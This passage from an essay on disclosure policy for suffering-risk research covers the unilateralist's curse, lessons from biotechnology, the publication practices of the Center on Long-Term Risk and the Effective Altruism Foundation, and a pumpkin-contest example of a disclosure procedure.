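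Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, under which people in this position defer to the group. How well this works depends on what counts as the group's decision. In the table, each of the five also has an assumed 10% chance of wrongly judging a useful idea to be dangerous.

| Who must agree before anyone publishes | Chance that a dangerous idea gets out | Chance that the group suppresses a useful idea |
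|---|---|---|
| Any one researcher | 41% | 0.001% |
| A majority | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

Giving everyone a veto reverses the curse, because the most pessimistic person then decides, even if they are mistaken. If dangerous and useful ideas are equally common, a veto beats a majority vote only when publishing a dangerous idea does more than about 47 times as much harm as publishing a useful one does good. People who fear s-risks may think the ratio is easily that high. But a useful idea might prevent an s-risk, and then the harm and the good are similar in size and a majority vote is much better.

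The table also assumes that the researchers make independent mistakes. If all five learned from the same teacher and share the same blind spot, they will be wrong together 10% of the time, whatever rule they use. This is a serious concern in a field where most people know one another.

Critics doubt that people need more conformity. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) suggests that people may already conform more than someone reasoning alone should, and that this could be about right for this situation. If so, adding a rule in favour of conformity would suppress too much.

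A researcher can also correct for the curse without a vote. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people misread the curse when they assume it affects every agent, because someone who knows they are fallible can act more cautiously. Suppose half of all ideas are safe and each of the five researchers is right 90% of the time. If one of them judges an idea safe and knows nothing else, she should be 90% confident that it is. If she then learns that the other four independently judged it dangerous, the probability that it is safe falls to 1 in 730. But if the others have said nothing, she has to consider whether they ever had the idea, because silence from people who never thought of it is no evidence that it is dangerous.

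### What carries over from biotechnology

Lewis and colleagues recommend anticipating hazards before doing the work, considering how much the information would help good and bad actors, and disclosing it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones. They had biology in mind, where the hazard is often a recipe. Some of their advice is harder to follow with s-risks because the hazard is usually an idea.

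Anticipating hazards works well for experiments. A team that wants to know which training conditions make a model spiteful can decide who will see the results before it trains anything. Anticipating hazards is harder in purely conceptual work, because researchers can't know that an idea is dangerous until they have had it. But they can still choose safer questions, such as how to make threats harmless rather than which threats would be most effective.

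Lewis and colleagues compare a harmful project to a puzzle in which the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous. For s-risks, the hardest piece is enormous power, so most ideas about them are minor pieces for now. But Lewis and colleagues also advise considering how a hazard will change as technology gets cheaper. An essay that is harmless today could become dangerous if powerful AI becomes widely available, because the essay will still be online.

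Lewis and colleagues compare the gains to each side by asking what the worst plausible misuse would be. Even very lethal toxins are hard to spread widely, so the botulinum finding could have helped a terrorist but probably not caused a global catastrophe. They think the case for at least limited disclosure may have been stronger. In 2001 Australian researchers published an altered mouse virus that killed even vaccinated mice, which raised fears that someone could make smallpox resist vaccines in the same way. Lewis and colleagues would demand a stronger reason for publishing in this case, since such a virus could threaten civilisation.

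By that standard, s-risks call for great caution. But biologists can usually name who would develop a vaccine and what kinds of group might attack, while someone writing about s-risks may have to guess who will control advanced AI decades from now. The comparison with biology is more useful when the information matters soon. For example, AI companies can already use a warning about accidental spite, while few people who would welcome a spiteful AI could do much with that warning.

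In the bird flu dispute, publishing the mutations could have helped someone make a dangerous virus, but hiding them would have made it harder to notice if a natural strain acquired them. Secrecy about s-risks has a similar drawback, because they can also arise by accident. If researchers don't publish what makes a model spiteful, a sadist will find it harder to build one, but developers will be more likely to create one by mistake.

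Selective disclosure is the hardest recommendation to apply to work on suffering risks. Lewis and colleagues suggest checking who gets access, avoiding drawing attention to possible misuse, and relying on jargon or practical knowledge that outsiders lack. A biologist can report that a virus has become more dangerous without publishing its sequence, but if the dangerous part is an idea that fits into one sentence, removing it may leave nothing to publish. Jargon also protects less than it used to, since anyone can ask a language model to explain it.

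Crawford and colleagues argue that telling a single key researcher can sometimes achieve almost all the benefits of sharing an idea while avoiding most of the risk. This works for a flaw that one engineer at an AI company can fix, but not for a question such as whether humans should settle space, which no single person can or should answer.

### What the organisations do

The Center on Long-Term Risk shares some of its work only with selected people. In its review of 2025, it says its strategic readiness research, much of which "remains non-public", has mainly supported its own work on AI personas and safe Pareto improvements. For collaborators, it wrote up parts of an internal "overseer's manual" on how to prevent AI systems from making serious mistakes in acausal trade.

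The practice predates the Center's independence. In 2019 its parent organisation, the Effective Altruism Foundation, gave nine internal papers to attendees of its workshops. Twenty-one AI safety and strategy researchers, including some from DeepMind and OpenAI, attended one of those workshops. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2023) told donors that it had developed methods for judging interventions against AI conflict and had published only some of this work.

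A paper may go unpublished for reasons other than danger. The Foundation wrote in its 2019 review that it was satisfied with its internal drafts but had fallen short of its goals for finished research that it could publish or share. In its 2025 review, the Center does not explain how much of the unpublished work is hazardous, how much is unfinished and how much is of little use to anyone else.

The Center on Long-Term Risk has become more open about what it studies. By August 2026 it had public research agendas for both of its main subjects, and the one on personas lists spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness among the traits it investigates. Its *Transparency* (2025) commits the organisation to being "as transparent as possible" about its activities and to learning from its mistakes. This promise is clearer about how the organisation runs itself than about which findings it will release.

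For 2026, the Center also planned to ask other s-risk researchers and contacts at AI companies for comments on its requests to those companies before sharing them more widely. If a reviewer sees how a request could backfire, the Center can change it before a company acts on it.

The Center for Reducing Suffering doesn't seem to have published a policy on disclosure. Its *CRS Fundraiser 2024* (2024) describes a year in which the center released research and books and launched a fellowship on s-risks. This suggests that the center leans towards openness, but outsiders can't tell what, if anything, it holds back.

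### The communication guidelines of 2019

The Foundation also tried to influence how other people write about the long-term future. In *EAF’s Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)*, Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) worry about readers who believe that the future will contain more bad than good, that they should act on their own judgement even if most people disagree, and that they should follow their ideas wherever these lead. Such a reader might decide to cause human extinction. Vollmer and colleagues expect that any attempt would fail or backfire, and would plausibly increase suffering.

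They therefore ask writers to discuss practical ways to reduce s-risks instead of how bad the future could be overall. They also ask writers to present opposing views fairly, encourage compromise, and put vivid descriptions of suffering in context. Before publishing, a writer should imagine what the least sophisticated reader might conclude, and consider asking people with different views for comments. Vollmer and colleagues suggest circulating riskier texts privately among researchers. They want writers to choose honesty when it conflicts with cooperation.

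Beckstead's *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (2019) makes matching requests of people who mainly want to prevent extinction. It asks them to acknowledge that a future without extinction could still contain great suffering, and to say when their arguments assume that future lives will be good on average. Beckstead worked at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder, and organisations including 80,000 Hours endorsed the guidelines.

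Neither text was public at first. Vollmer and colleagues asked readers to check with them before passing theirs on, and Beckstead wrote that his was not intended for publication. Knutsson (2019), a former researcher at the Foundation's research institute, objected that the two organisations were coordinating behind the scenes to discourage pessimistic views. He pointed out that the Open Philanthropy Project had awarded the Foundation $1 million in July 2019, with Beckstead as one of the grant's two investigators, and asked whether the money was partly meant to silence such views. He reports that the Foundation declined to answer his questions.

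In its own review, the Foundation said it expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and gave the $1 million grant as an example. This supports part of the account by connecting the guidelines to the money, but it doesn't show that the funder made silence a condition. Knutsson also had a stake in the dispute, because he had written a paper on the kind of argument that, under the guidelines, people should handle carefully. A reply to *Problems in effective altruism and what to do about them* dismisses such complaints as petty, and calls guidelines that avoid encouraging people to end the world "very reasonable".

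The Foundation later released the guidelines and said it should have done so sooner. Nothing in them was dangerous to know, so keeping them private had little benefit. Withholding them made advice on considerate writing look like part of a secret deal and gave a critic good reason to wonder what else the two organisations had agreed.

If writers follow this advice and avoid saying how bad they think the future could be, readers get a weaker version of the case for working on s-risks and have less chance to find its flaws. Circulating the full argument privately only partly solves this, because the people who receive it are more likely to share its assumptions.

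### What outsiders cannot check

Secrecy makes claims of robustness especially hard to check, because readers can't notice that a list they haven't seen leaves out a way of backfiring. If DiGiovanni is right about unawareness, any small group's list will have such gaps.

An invented example shows what a donor loses. Suppose a donor thinks a project is equally likely to help or harm. An organisation reviews it privately and reports that it is robust. If the organisation approves 90% of helpful projects and 30% of harmful ones, the chance that this one helps rises to

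0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%

If it approves 80% of harmful projects, the chance is about 53%, and the donor has learned almost nothing from the review. To know which figure is closer to the truth, the donor would need to see how the organisation reached its verdicts.

Organisations can reduce this problem without publishing everything. They could show the private work to a reviewer who doesn't depend on them for money, and let that reviewer publish a verdict. Outside checking helped in the botulinum case, where laboratories outside the original team found the mistake once they had samples. Organisations could also give general reasons for withholding something, such as "this would help people make threats" or "we haven't finished checking it", so that donors can at least tell whether the work is being withheld because it is dangerous or because it is unfinished.

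### A decision procedure, tried on a pumpkin contest

The advice in these sources can be combined into a procedure. To illustrate, suppose Maya helps run a village contest for the heaviest pumpkin. She realises that nobody looks inside the pumpkins, so a grower could hollow one out, fill it with wet sand and seal it again. One sentence is enough to reveal this trick, as it is for many ideas about s-risks.

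1. **Decide what the work is for before going further.** Maya wants a fair contest. She doesn't need to find out which filling is hardest to detect, so she doesn't try.
2. **Find out what people already know.** She reads old contest reports and finds no mention of the trick. She doesn't ask on the growers' online forum, because the question would spread the idea.
3. **Compare what each side would gain.** She guesses that 5 of the 100 growers would cheat if they knew how. The other 95 could do little with the information, while the head judge could prevent all the cheating by cutting open the winner.
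4. **Ask a few people to judge independently.** She consults two retired judges who are not close friends of hers, and each answers before hearing what the others think. All three favour keeping the idea from the growers for now. If each of them has an independent 10% chance of misjudging the question, the majority will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. Consulting 20 people would reduce that further, but one of them would probably talk.
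5. **Tell the smallest group that can act.** Maya tells the head judge, who agrees to cut open the winning pumpkin. If he had refused, she could have given him a deadline and then gone to the organising committee.
6. **Publish what is safe, and decide when to reconsider the rest.** The judge announces the new inspection before the contest. Afterwards Maya describes the trick in the growers' newsletter so that other villages can check their own winners.

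The procedure is easier to follow in Maya's case than with s-risks, because she knows who might cheat, who can stop them and when the contest will be over. A researcher who thinks of a new way for AI systems to threaten one another may find that nobody can prevent it yet. She could tell a few people who work on defences, publish any general safeguard that doesn't reveal the threat, and decide in advance what would make her tell more people. For example, she might contact AI companies as soon as one of them lets its models negotiate without human approval.
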